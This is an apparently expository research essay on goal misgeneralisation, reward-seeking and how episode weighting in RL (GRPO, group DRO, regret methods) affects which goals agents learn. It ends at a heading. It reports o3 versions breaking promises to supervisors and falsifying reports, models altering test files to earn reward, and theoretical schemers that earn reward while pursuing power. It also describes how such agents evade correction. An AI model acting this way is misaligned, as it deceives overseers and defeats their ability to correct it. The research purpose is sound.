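CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, the skilful pursuit of the wrong goal. Reaching the coin ended the episode and gave a reward of 10, the only reward available. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

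They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, getting the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often, and a larger share of random levels helped further. This is a strong effect for so few episodes. The minority groups make up 5% of Waterbirds, yet ordinary training still does badly on them. One possible reason is that a network can memorise the 240 minority photographs much more easily than the right actions in about 2,000 game levels.

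The effect of diverging episodes depends on more than their share. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and it learned to run to the corner. When they then placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often outside the corner. Perhaps running to the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese, so it lost little reward by following the proxy. The regret methods in a later section measure this lost reward directly.

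A proxy can also be a step toward the intended outcome. In a third game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Only training levels with spare keys would have penalised this.

A designer may also misidentify the proxy. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The actor had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall, which the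 critic had learned to value.

### Three targets and four kinds of episode

An agent trained to write programs could acquire any of three targets. The first is the intended outcome, a program that does what the user asked for. The second is a visible proxy, which might be passing the tests supplied with the task, as the end of the level is in CoinRun. The third is reward itself, meaning whatever scores highly with the grader, the process that computes the reward. An agent with this target is a reward-seeking agent.

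The table shows how each target fares in four kinds of episode.

| Kind of episode | Example | Intended outcome | Visible proxy | Reward itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | The supplied tests catch every error | high reward | high reward | high reward |
| The proxy diverges and the grading is correct | The supplied tests miss an error that the grader catches | high reward | low reward | high reward |
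| The grading is wrong | The grader uses only the supplied tests, and one of them is faulty | low reward | high reward | high reward |
| The agent is wrong about the grading | The agent expects the grader to use only the supplied tests, but it checks the whole program | high reward | low reward | low reward until the agent's expectation changes |

To see what weights do, suppose the targets agree in 90 of 100 episodes. In five of the others, the proxy diverges and the grading is correct, and in the remaining five, the grading is wrong. The agent's expectations about the grader are always correct, and each episode gives a reward of 1 or 0. The next table shows the weighted average reward for a perfectly competent agent with each target.

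| Weights | Intended outcome | Visible proxy | Reward itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Correctly graded diverging episodes × 10 | 97% | 66% | 100% |
| Misgraded episodes × 10 | 66% | 97% | 100% |
| Correctly graded diverging episodes × 10, misgraded ones removed | 100% | 64% | 100% |

Giving diverging episodes extra weight discourages the agent from relying on the proxy when those episodes are graded correctly, but encourages it to when they are graded wrongly. The effect of upweighting minority examples in classification depends on their labels in the same way.

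The last column stays at 100% whatever the weights, because a reward-seeking agent that always predicts the grader correctly, and has the skill to act on its predictions, earns the highest possible reward in every episode. Similarly, a network with zero loss on every training example is optimal under every weighting. An agent that pursues the intended outcome can match the reward-seeking agent only if every misgraded episode has a weight of zero or a corrected reward, so reweighting can at best produce a tie between them.

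The counterpart in Waterbirds would be a training set in which every photograph has its label printed in one corner. A classifier could read the print and ignore the bird. Balancing the groups would not help, because the print matches the label in every group, even on mislabeled photographs.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct. The two policies behave differently only where the evaluator would make a mistake.

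### Agents that are wrong about the grader

The fourth kind of episode can reveal a reward-seeking agent. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they fine-tuned two copies of a language model, each on a different set of invented articles, memos and other documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. Giving the leadership the opposite preference matters because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that its developers wanted the same thing.

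Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken, grader rewards completion | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty |
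|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. So did tests of harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on style grew during training relative to that of users, company leadership and a fictional law. The balance among those three changed much less. The results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning on documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs.

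These experiments measured behaviour without rewarding it. If training rewarded the model for keeping its promises, it could change what the model pursues, or it could only correct the model's belief about the grader. Correcting the belief is enough to earn full reward, so the episode would then no longer penalise reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues warn that alignment training may work this way, teaching a model what graders reward in particular settings without changing what it pursues.

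Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes the same problem with "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI system high reward for doing something undesirable. A reward-seeking system that trusts the offer should accept it. Training against that choice may only teach the system to distrust such offers. The training could also favour a system that gives up reward now to remain in use, and that kind of system would be harder to detect. Such episodes are therefore probably more useful as tests than as heavily weighted training data.

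Misgraded episodes may do more harm than the earlier table suggests, because they can strengthen reward-seeking as well as a particular proxy. Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that had been trained on coding tasks and had learned to earn reward by altering the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, reversing the beliefs about the grader shifted its choice between two equivalent coding styles by 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned altering test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to alter them.

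### The behavioural selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) give a general account of why training fails to penalise some targets. They treat an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning gives a pattern more influence if it leads to actions that earn high reward. To predict how much influence a motivation will gain, they trace the effects of its actions through a causal graph. In their example of a coding agent, the actions affect the number of tests passed and the score a judge model gives the work. These add up to the reward, which determines how much influence the motivation has once the system is in use.

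Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible in this graph:

- Fitness-seekers aim at reward, at influence in deployment, or at something else closely tied to being selected.
- Schemers aim at something that being selected would help them achieve, such as long-term power, so they earn reward for as long as that serves their goal.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations that together earn the maximum reward, for instance passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the judge in conversations.

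A kludge, a fitness-seeker and a schemer can't be penalised by reweighting the existing episodes, because all three earn full reward in training. New kinds of episode could still expose a kludge, because its narrow motivations may not fit them, but a competent fitness-seeker or schemer would work out what the new episodes reward.

The intended motivation does equally well only if the reward always follows the developer's intentions. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that developers bring reward and intentions closer together by correcting the reward, or by changing the instructions during training so that the rewarded behaviour is also what they asked for. Misgraded episodes are ambiguous too. An agent that loses reward for refusing to hard-code the answer to a faulty test might start to value reward more, or it might conclude that its developers want hard-coded answers.

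The motivation that training produces depends on more than which motivations earn high reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to the evidence in Bayesian inference, where the conclusion also depends on the prior. For example, earlier training on human text may favour the intended motivation, while simplicity may favour a single goal that works in every episode. Many current models probably never try some of the tricks that would earn more reward, so training cannot reinforce those tricks. Mallen and Shlegeris also concede that their model would help little if each update depended heavily on the system's earlier development.

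The starting point matters most when two motivations earn the same reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) shows this with a simple policy that chooses among a few options. If options $a$ and $b$ have probabilities $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ and both earn the reward $r$, while the average reward is $\bar r$, then under gradient training

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} = (\pi_a-\pi_b)\,(r-\bar r).$$

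As long as some other option earns less, $r$ is above the average, so whichever of the two starts out more likely gains on the other. Weighting an episode multiplies the right-hand side by a positive number, which changes the speed but not the direction. In simulations with one aligned and one misaligned motivation, training success looked the same whichever dominated, but behaviour in new situations differed.

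*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports a related effect in models that combine two policies for answering questions, called Alice and Bob. Reinforcement learning on one version of a set of questions improved accuracy on that version but reduced it to 0% on another version of the same questions. The probability of the Bob policy approached 1, so training had changed which policy the model used without removing its ability to answer.

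### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) asks when a model will learn to reason about reward instead of learning each task directly. In each training environment, let $p$ be the probability that the model reasons about reward in a given attempt. The reward-seeking skill $s_R$ is its expected reward when it does so, and the local skill $s_L$ is its expected reward when it doesn't. Its overall expected reward is

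$$J = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L.$$

Writing $p$ as a logistic function of a parameter $z$ gives

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(s_R-s_L).$$

If the skill gap $s_R - s_L$ is positive, training makes reasoning about reward more common, but slowly at first. With a gap of 0.4, the derivative is 0.004 at $p = 1\%$ and 0.036 at $p = 10\%$, nine times as large.

While $p$ is small, the local skill gets almost all the practice and may catch up before reward-seeking spreads. The outcome depends partly on each skill's learnability, or how fast it improves for a given amount of practice. Reward-seeking can win if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves fast enough to overtake the local skill.

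The third quantity is transfer, the extent to which progress in one environment carries over to others. Knowing how to play CoinRun may not help with writing sonnets, but working out what a grader rewards could help with both. Suppose that 10% of progress in reward-seeking carries over to every other environment, compared with 0.1% for local skills. If transfers add up, training on 100 similar environments multiplies the learning speed for reward-seeking by $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$ and for local skills by about 1.1.

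In the simulations, more diverse training therefore made reward-seeking more likely. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to take over, and the relation was roughly linear on logarithmic axes. The effect requires that reward-seeking has a higher skill on average than the local skills and transfers at least as well. *Physics of RL* acknowledges several unrealistic assumptions, such as sorting every attempt into two types, and proposes experiments to test the model. The effect could also be weaker if some local skills are general, such as arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with graders.

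### Episode weights in the toy model

*Physics of RL* does not vary the weights of individual episodes, so the effects here are inferred from its assumptions. Reweighting changes the average skill gap by changing how much each episode counts. Suppose the local skill is a visible proxy that always succeeds in 95% of episodes and always fails in the other 5%, where the proxy diverges and the grading is correct. Reasoning about reward succeeds 90% of the time in both groups. The average skill gap is $0.90 - 0.95 = -0.05$, so training favours the proxy. If the diverging episodes get half of the total weight, the gap becomes $0.90 - 0.50 = 0.40$, and training favours reward-seeking.

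The same weights also push the local skill toward the intended outcome. If the skill comes to achieve that outcome in every episode, the gap falls to −0.10 and reward-seeking loses its advantage. Upweighting should therefore be safest when the model rarely reasons about reward and can learn the intended outcome quickly. When episodes are misgraded, the model can't close the gap through honest work, only by reasoning about reward or by learning the wrong behaviour as a habit.

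Within a single environment, a weight speeds up both kinds of learning equally, so their relative learnability stays the same. The table illustrates the less obvious effect on transfer, using the 100 environments from before with half of the total weight on five of them. It shows the learning speeds at the start, relative to a single environment with no transfer.

| Environments | Reward-seeking | Local skill | Ratio |
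|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, equal weights | 10.9 | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| The five upweighted ones | 19.0 | 10.1 | 1.9 |
| The other 95 | 10.5 | 0.6 | 16.7 |

Heavy weights help local skills catch up in the upweighted environments but leave them further behind everywhere else. Adding many new kinds of diverging episode would instead raise the number of environments from which reward-seeking can benefit. The variety that discouraged the visible proxy in CoinRun could thus make reward-seeking more likely in a model that already reasons about graders.

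### The case that agents rarely aim at reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that trained agents will not generally come to care mainly about reward. In the methods Turner considers, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. When a robot earns reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens the computations that led it to recognise the trash and reach for it. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already helping to choose the robot's actions.

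Turner thinks this holds even though training selects for high reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal, reaching red objects and getting reward. An agent that already cares about clearing trash would also have a reason not to press its reward button, since pressing it would train the agent to care about the button instead.

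If Turner is right, visible proxies are the main concern, and correctly graded diverging episodes are a much better remedy than the last column of the earlier tables suggests. CoinRun fits this view, because a habit of moving right explains the agent's behaviour without any idea of reward. But Turner allows that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since they would be useful in every task. Turner also leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model.

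The o3 results concern that open case. A model with a fixed habit of finishing tasks would break promises about equally often whatever the grader rewarded, so such a habit cannot explain the late model's drop from 87% to 9%. Turner's mechanism could still explain how the model became sensitive to what the grader rewarded, if the model sometimes reasoned about graders and training strengthened that reasoning when reward followed. Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts from two o3 versions on tests designed to detect reward-seeking, so such reasoning was already common enough for training to strengthen.

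## How a weight on an episode changes a policy update

In reinforcement learning, a weight on an episode multiplies the change the episode makes to the policy. Diverging episodes that make up 1% of training need a weight of 11 to supply 10% of the total weight, and rarer ones need much larger weights. No weight has any effect when every attempt at an episode earns the same reward, which is likely when the agent almost never tries the intended behaviour. The usual training methods for language models also rescale updates, which can weaken or cancel the weights a designer adds.

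### The weighted policy gradient

Let $x$ be the situation in which an episode starts, such as a maze or a prompt for a language model, and let $y$ be the agent's whole attempt. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward that the current policy earns from the same start:

$$A(x,y) = R(x,y) - b(x).$$

If a mouse reaches the cheese in two out of ten attempts at a maze, each success has an advantage of 0.8 and each failure has an advantage of −0.2. Policy gradient methods make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

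Suppose that episodes of kind $k$ make up a fraction $f_k$ of training and have the weight $w_k$. The average update is then

$$g = \sum_k f_k\, w_k\; \mathbb{E}_k\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make attempt $y$ more likely. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, train language models with a sum of this form in which each $k$ is a task, such as logic puzzles or arithmetic.

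A designer can set the frequency and the weight, but the expectation depends on what the agent does and how the grader scores it. A positive weight cannot change the sign of an advantage, so upweighting a misgraded episode only makes the step toward the wrong behaviour bigger.

### The size of the weights

If diverging episodes have the frequency $f$ and all other episodes have a weight of 1, the weight that gives the diverging ones a share $s$ of the total is

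$$w = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

For a share of 10%, this is roughly $1/(9f)$. Large weights also make the update noisier, because a few episodes then dominate the average. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{(w_1 + \dots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2}.$$

The effective sample size of a weighted batch is the number of equally weighted episodes that would average out random noise as well as the batch does, assuming all episodes are about equally noisy. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 9,900 episodes with weight 1 and 100 with weight 11, it is $11{,}000^2 / 22{,}000 = 5{,}500$.

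| Diverging share of training | Weight needed for 10% | Diverging episodes in 10,000 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 100 | 5,500 |
| 0.1% | 111 | 10 | 925 |
| 0.01% | 1,111 | 1 | 99 |

In the last row, a tenth of the update depends on a single episode. If the agent succeeded there by luck, training reinforces whatever it happened to do. (The 10% target is only an example. The next section covers how large a share agents have needed in experiments.)

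### Weighting and sampling

The designer could instead start 10% of episodes in diverging situations and leave every weight at 1. As with resampling and reweighting in classification, the average update is the same because it depends only on the product $f_k w_k$, but the noise is lower. All 10,000 episodes count equally, so the effective sample size stays at 10,000, and 1,000 of them are diverging instead of 100.

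Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, prove a more general result for agents that learn from stored experience. Among combinations of sampling frequencies and losses with the same expected gradient, the variance is lowest when every gradient step has the same size and prioritisation comes entirely from the sampling frequencies. The difference can be small in practice, since replacing prioritised sampling with a modified loss did not hurt performance on one standard set of control tasks. But their weights came from the size of prediction errors, and a weight of 1,111 on one episode is much more extreme.

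The number of distinct situations also matters, and weighting does not increase it. If 100 mazes each get a weight of 11, there are still only 100 of them. Starting ten episodes in each maze gives the agent fresh attempts, unlike showing a classifier the same photograph ten times, but the agent may still memorise the routes. More variety requires a generator that can produce 1,000 different diverging mazes. Many real tasks have no such generator, and weighting is then more practical.

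### Episodes with zero advantage

If every attempt at an episode earns the same reward, each reward equals the average. All the advantages are therefore zero, and they stay zero even when multiplied by a weight of 1,111.

Weights likewise have no effect once a classifier's training losses are all zero, but that happens only when its predictions are right. In reinforcement learning, the advantage is also zero when every attempt fails. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets no reward in any maze with the cheese elsewhere, so the mazes that could correct its policy do not change it, whatever their weight.

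The difference arises because an agent generates its own data. A classifier that gets an image wrong still receives the right label. Nobody gives the mouse the correct route, so it has to find the cheese at least once before training can reinforce the behaviour. In Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), *Ray Interference*, the size of the update in a simple choice problem depends on the probability $u$ of the correct action:

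$$\text{supervised learning: } 1-u, \qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } u(1-u).$$

At $u = 1\%$, the supervised update is 100 times as large. Weighting by $1/u$ would close the gap on average, and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that one recent method does this. But the agent still has to succeed before there is anything to weight.

Learning the common episodes can also make the rare ones worse. Schaul and colleagues analyse an agent with two equally common situations that require opposite actions, and a shared parameter that favours one action in both. Let $u$ and $v$ be its success rates in the two. Adding a weight $w$ on the first situation to their equations gives a rate of change for $u$ proportional to

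$$u(1-u)\,\big[\,2w\,u(1-u) - v(1-v)\,\big].$$

With $v = 50\%$ and $u = 5\%$, the bracket is negative at $w = 1$, so the agent gets worse at the first situation while it learns the second. Any weight above 2.6 makes the bracket positive. At $u = 0.1\%$ the weight has to exceed 125, and at $u = 0$ no weight is large enough. If the first situation made up only 1% of training, these thresholds would be 99 times higher.

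Once the agent has mastered the second situation, the interference disappears and $u$ can rise again, but very slowly, because $u(1-u)$ is tiny by then. Schaul and colleagues found such plateaus under reinforcement learning, but none when they trained the same model with supervised learning. Weights added early, before the proxy has replaced the intended behaviour, can therefore be much smaller than weights added later.

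### Getting the first success

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested what happens when a model never gets a first success. A small language model had to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its branches. With ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never produced a correct answer. They tried four reinforcement learning methods, and all four ended with a success rate of zero, even though three had features meant to help when rewards are rare, such as credit for intermediate steps.

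Adding easier problems solved this without any change to the algorithm. When half of the training problems had five branches of five nodes, the model reached about 85% on the hard ones. Two other kinds of easy problem did not work. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. Both strategies earned full reward on the easy half and none on the hard half, so the average reward stalled at about 0.5.

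Those habits are small-scale proxies, and extra weight on the hard problems could not have removed them while the model's success rate on those problems was zero. This suggests that the diverging episodes should include some in which the agent already does the intended thing occasionally. These episodes must not be so easy that the proxy still earns the reward.

Extra weight on a zero-advantage episode can have the unwanted effect of pulling the policy back toward the model that training started from. Many training objectives include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from that model, and a designer who multiplies the whole loss instead of just the advantages also multiplies this penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines training on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved either every time or never in 512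 attempts. The advantages vanished and the penalty drove the updates.

### Group-relative normalisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason, estimates advantages from several attempts at the same prompt. (These attempts are a "group" in GRPO's terminology, which has nothing to do with minority groups.) The model answers a prompt $G$ times, a checker gives each answer a reward $R_i$, and the advantage is

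$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the $G$ rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58.

Dividing by $\sigma$ cancels a weight applied by scaling the reward. If a designer multiplies the reward on diverging episodes by 11 to make them count more, $R_i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ all grow by the same factor and the advantages stay the same. *Plan-R1* (2025), on route planning for vehicles, warns that the division can distort priorities that designers have expressed through the scale of the reward. A weight changes the update only if the designer applies it after the normalisation.

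Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what the division does when rewards are 0 or 1. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, the update for the prompt is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradient directions of the right and wrong answers. A prompt with evenly split answers produces the largest update, and a prompt with unanimous answers produces none. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, has $\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma$. Compared with that variant, GRPO gives more influence to prompts that the model nearly always or hardly ever solves. For large $G$, it is equivalent to a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ on a prompt with success rate $p$, which is 2 at 50% and 4.6 at 5%.

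Other papers disagree on whether this division is desirable. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets it as a useful adjustment of the step size, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that dropping it reduces bias but makes the gradient more variable. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a drawback of keeping it for prompts whose rewards hardly vary, where dividing by a small number amplifies noise.

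### Silent prompts and added weights

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ answers earn the same reward is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using success rates from an 8-billion-parameter model. With eight answers per prompt, 44% of the problems would produce no update. With 64 answers, 17% still would, partly because the model always solved or always failed 11% of the problems.

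Silent prompts change the share of the policy update that a weight gives to diverging prompts. Suppose that diverging prompts make up 1% of training and have a weight of 11, which is intended to give them a 10% share, and that the model solves ordinary prompts 90% of the time. If the difference between right and wrong answers is equally large for both kinds of prompt, the formulas of Bay and Yearick give the shares below for eight answers per prompt.

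| Success rate on diverging prompts | Diverging prompts with no update | Their share of the update, GRPO | Their share, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 20% | 24% |
| 5% | 66% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 92% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The weight of 11 has less effect the more the model relies on the proxy. GRPO's own rescaling barely helps at low success rates, because an update of zero stays zero when rescaled.

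DAPO, another variant, discards silent prompts and samples new ones. Ramesh and colleagues point out that this doesn't restore the intended proportions, since the remaining batch favours tasks with fewer silent prompts. Their sampler keeps drawing prompts from each task until the batch contains the intended number of informative ones. It oversamples to make up for the expected losses, so if 66% of a task's prompts are silent, it draws about three times the intended number. For diverging prompts with a 1% success rate, it would need to draw 13 times the intended number.

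A weight should also apply to all the answers to a prompt, not just the right ones. Decugis and colleagues varied the balance between right and wrong answers while training models on programming problems. Giving more influence to right answers made the models' output less varied, and training tended to collapse onto a few solutions. Output became more varied when wrong answers had more influence, but taking this too far could block learning. They recommend starting with an even balance, and using the same weight for every answer to a prompt preserves it.

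### Group DRO over prompts

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang et al., 2026) lets an algorithm set the weights. The method adapts group DRO to prompts and groups them by difficulty, so nobody has to label the groups. For each prompt, it tracks how often at least one of eight answers was right, and it uses this rate to sort the prompts into ten bins covering 0% to 100%. A prompt changes bins as the model improves, but only when its rate crosses a boundary by a clear margin.

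As in ordinary group DRO, a bin's weight grows exponentially with its loss. At each step $t$, the method updates a score for every bin $b$ and turns it into a weight:

$$S_t(b) = 0.88\, S_{t-1}(b) + 0.12\, \bar\ell_t(b), \qquad \omega_t(b) = e^{0.65\, S_t(b)}.$$

Here $\bar\ell_t(b)$ is the average loss on the bin's prompts. The method also divides this loss by the bin's share of the batch, so that rare bins are not outweighed by common ones. It then multiplies each prompt's normalised advantages by its bin's weight, capped at 15. The weights do not cancel because this multiplication comes after the division by $\sigma$.

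A second limit, which may matter more, is that the training settings clip advantages to the range from −5 to 5. With the four answers per prompt used in training, a normalised advantage never exceeds 1.73, so clipping before weighting has no effect. If clipping happens after weighting, it cuts off the largest advantages when the weight is above 2.9.

Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows how often at least one of eight answers to a test problem was correct. For the last column, they left the weights unchanged and varied the number of answers per prompt from 2 to 12, keeping the average at four.

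| Model size | GRPO | Weighted prompts | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The weights added between 5 and 7 percentage points, and extra answers did about as well. When a behaviour is rare, extra answers also raise the chance of a first success, which weights cannot do. At a success rate of 1%, that chance is 4% with four answers and 11% with twelve. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which probably inflates the results for all three methods. In a smaller study that measured the worst group directly, accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 39.6%.

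It is less clear that the weights followed difficulty. Ramesh and colleagues object to using the GRPO loss to set group weights, because it can be zero both when every answer is wrong and when every answer is right. Their objection applies here because the normalised advantages for a prompt always add up to zero. Apart from the KL penalty, the loss on every prompt is therefore zero immediately after sampling. Differences between bins must come from that penalty and from changes in the policy since the model wrote the answers. Early in training, the weights favoured prompts that the model solved more often than the typical prompt.

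Ramesh and colleagues instead base their task weights on the reward and on how fast each task is improving. When they used the reward alone, almost all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst. The full method, which combines these weights with their sampler, raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 points over GRPO and by about 6 points over DAPO.

Neither method groups prompts by whether the reward and the intended outcome diverge, and difficulty is a poor substitute. Suppose a coding agent relies on the supplied tests. When the grader catches an error that those tests miss, the agent earns little reward, so the prompt lands in a hard bin with problems that are simply difficult. If a supplied test is faulty and the agent writes code to satisfy it, the agent earns full reward and the prompt looks easy. If the agent instead writes a correct program that fails the faulty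 test, the prompt looks hard, and extra weight pushes the agent toward satisfying the test. Just Train Twice has the same problem with mislabeled examples.

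## Finding and amplifying diverging episodes by regret

A designer must find diverging episodes before giving them more weight. High regret is one sign of such an episode, because an agent pursuing a proxy goal earns much less than it could when the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this idea in three maze games. Training on high-regret mazes usually prevented goal misgeneralisation with far fewer diverging mazes than ordinary training needed. The method failed when the regret estimates were poor or no diverging maze appeared, and it depends on the reward being correct in the rare mazes.

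### Regret and diverging levels

A level is one complete setting of a game, such as a maze with its walls, the mouse's starting point and the position of the cheese. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is the gap between the best possible return there and the return that $\pi$ gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V^R$ is the expected return under the reward function $R$. Let $R$ stand for the intended goal and $\tilde R$ for the proxy. A level is non-diverging if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

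$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

A level diverges by more than $C$ if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has regret above $C$ under the intended goal. (The paper's term for such a level is "distinguishing".) A maze with the cheese walled off does not diverge, wherever the cheese is, because no policy can get any reward there. The training methods do not use this classification, so the designer does not need to know the proxy.

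### Two theorems

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels diverge by more than $C$, and the rest are non-diverging. After training, the agent faces a mixture with a larger diverging share $\beta > \alpha$. Training rarely finds the best policy exactly, so let the optimisation error $\varepsilon$ be the most that the trained policy's value can fall short of the best possible value.

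Abdel Sadek and colleagues first prove that maximising average return permits the wrong goal. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy after training and satisfies both

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

and

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{use}}) - \beta C,$$

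where $\Lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\Lambda_{\text{use}}$ are the two mixtures of levels. The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. This costs nothing in non-diverging levels and at most 1 in diverging ones, so the average cost in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the permitted error. With $\alpha = 1\%$, $\varepsilon = 2\%$, $\beta = 100\%$ and $C = 0.9$, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.9 afterwards.

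The other theorem concerns minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose regret is smallest under the worst mixture of levels:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{use}}) - \varepsilon$$

for every possible $\Lambda_{\text{use}}$. The agent can see the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them, and the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of zero therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, including the diverging ones.

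The guarantee is close to a restatement of the objective, and the same $\varepsilon$ is a much stricter demand here. If a policy's average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, its average regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Regret is never negative, so its average in the diverging levels, $G_{\text{div}}$, satisfies

$$\alpha\, G_{\text{div}} \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{or}\qquad G_{\text{div}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

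For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a diverging share of 1% gives no useful limit, and a share of 10% limits the regret to 0.2. Minimax regret limits it to 0.02 whatever the share, but it is unclear whether training can get that close to the minimax solution in practice. The first theorem shows that a bad policy is possible but doesn't show that training will find it. In CoinRun, ordinary training with the coin moved in 2% of levels did much better than such a policy.

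The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be left or right of a fork, and the mouse cannot see which and has time to try only one side. The worst-case regret is then at least 0.5 for every policy. A policy with a regret of 0.5 in all other mazes still counts as optimal, even though better behaviour is possible there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refined version of the objective could correct this.

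### Why regret and not low return

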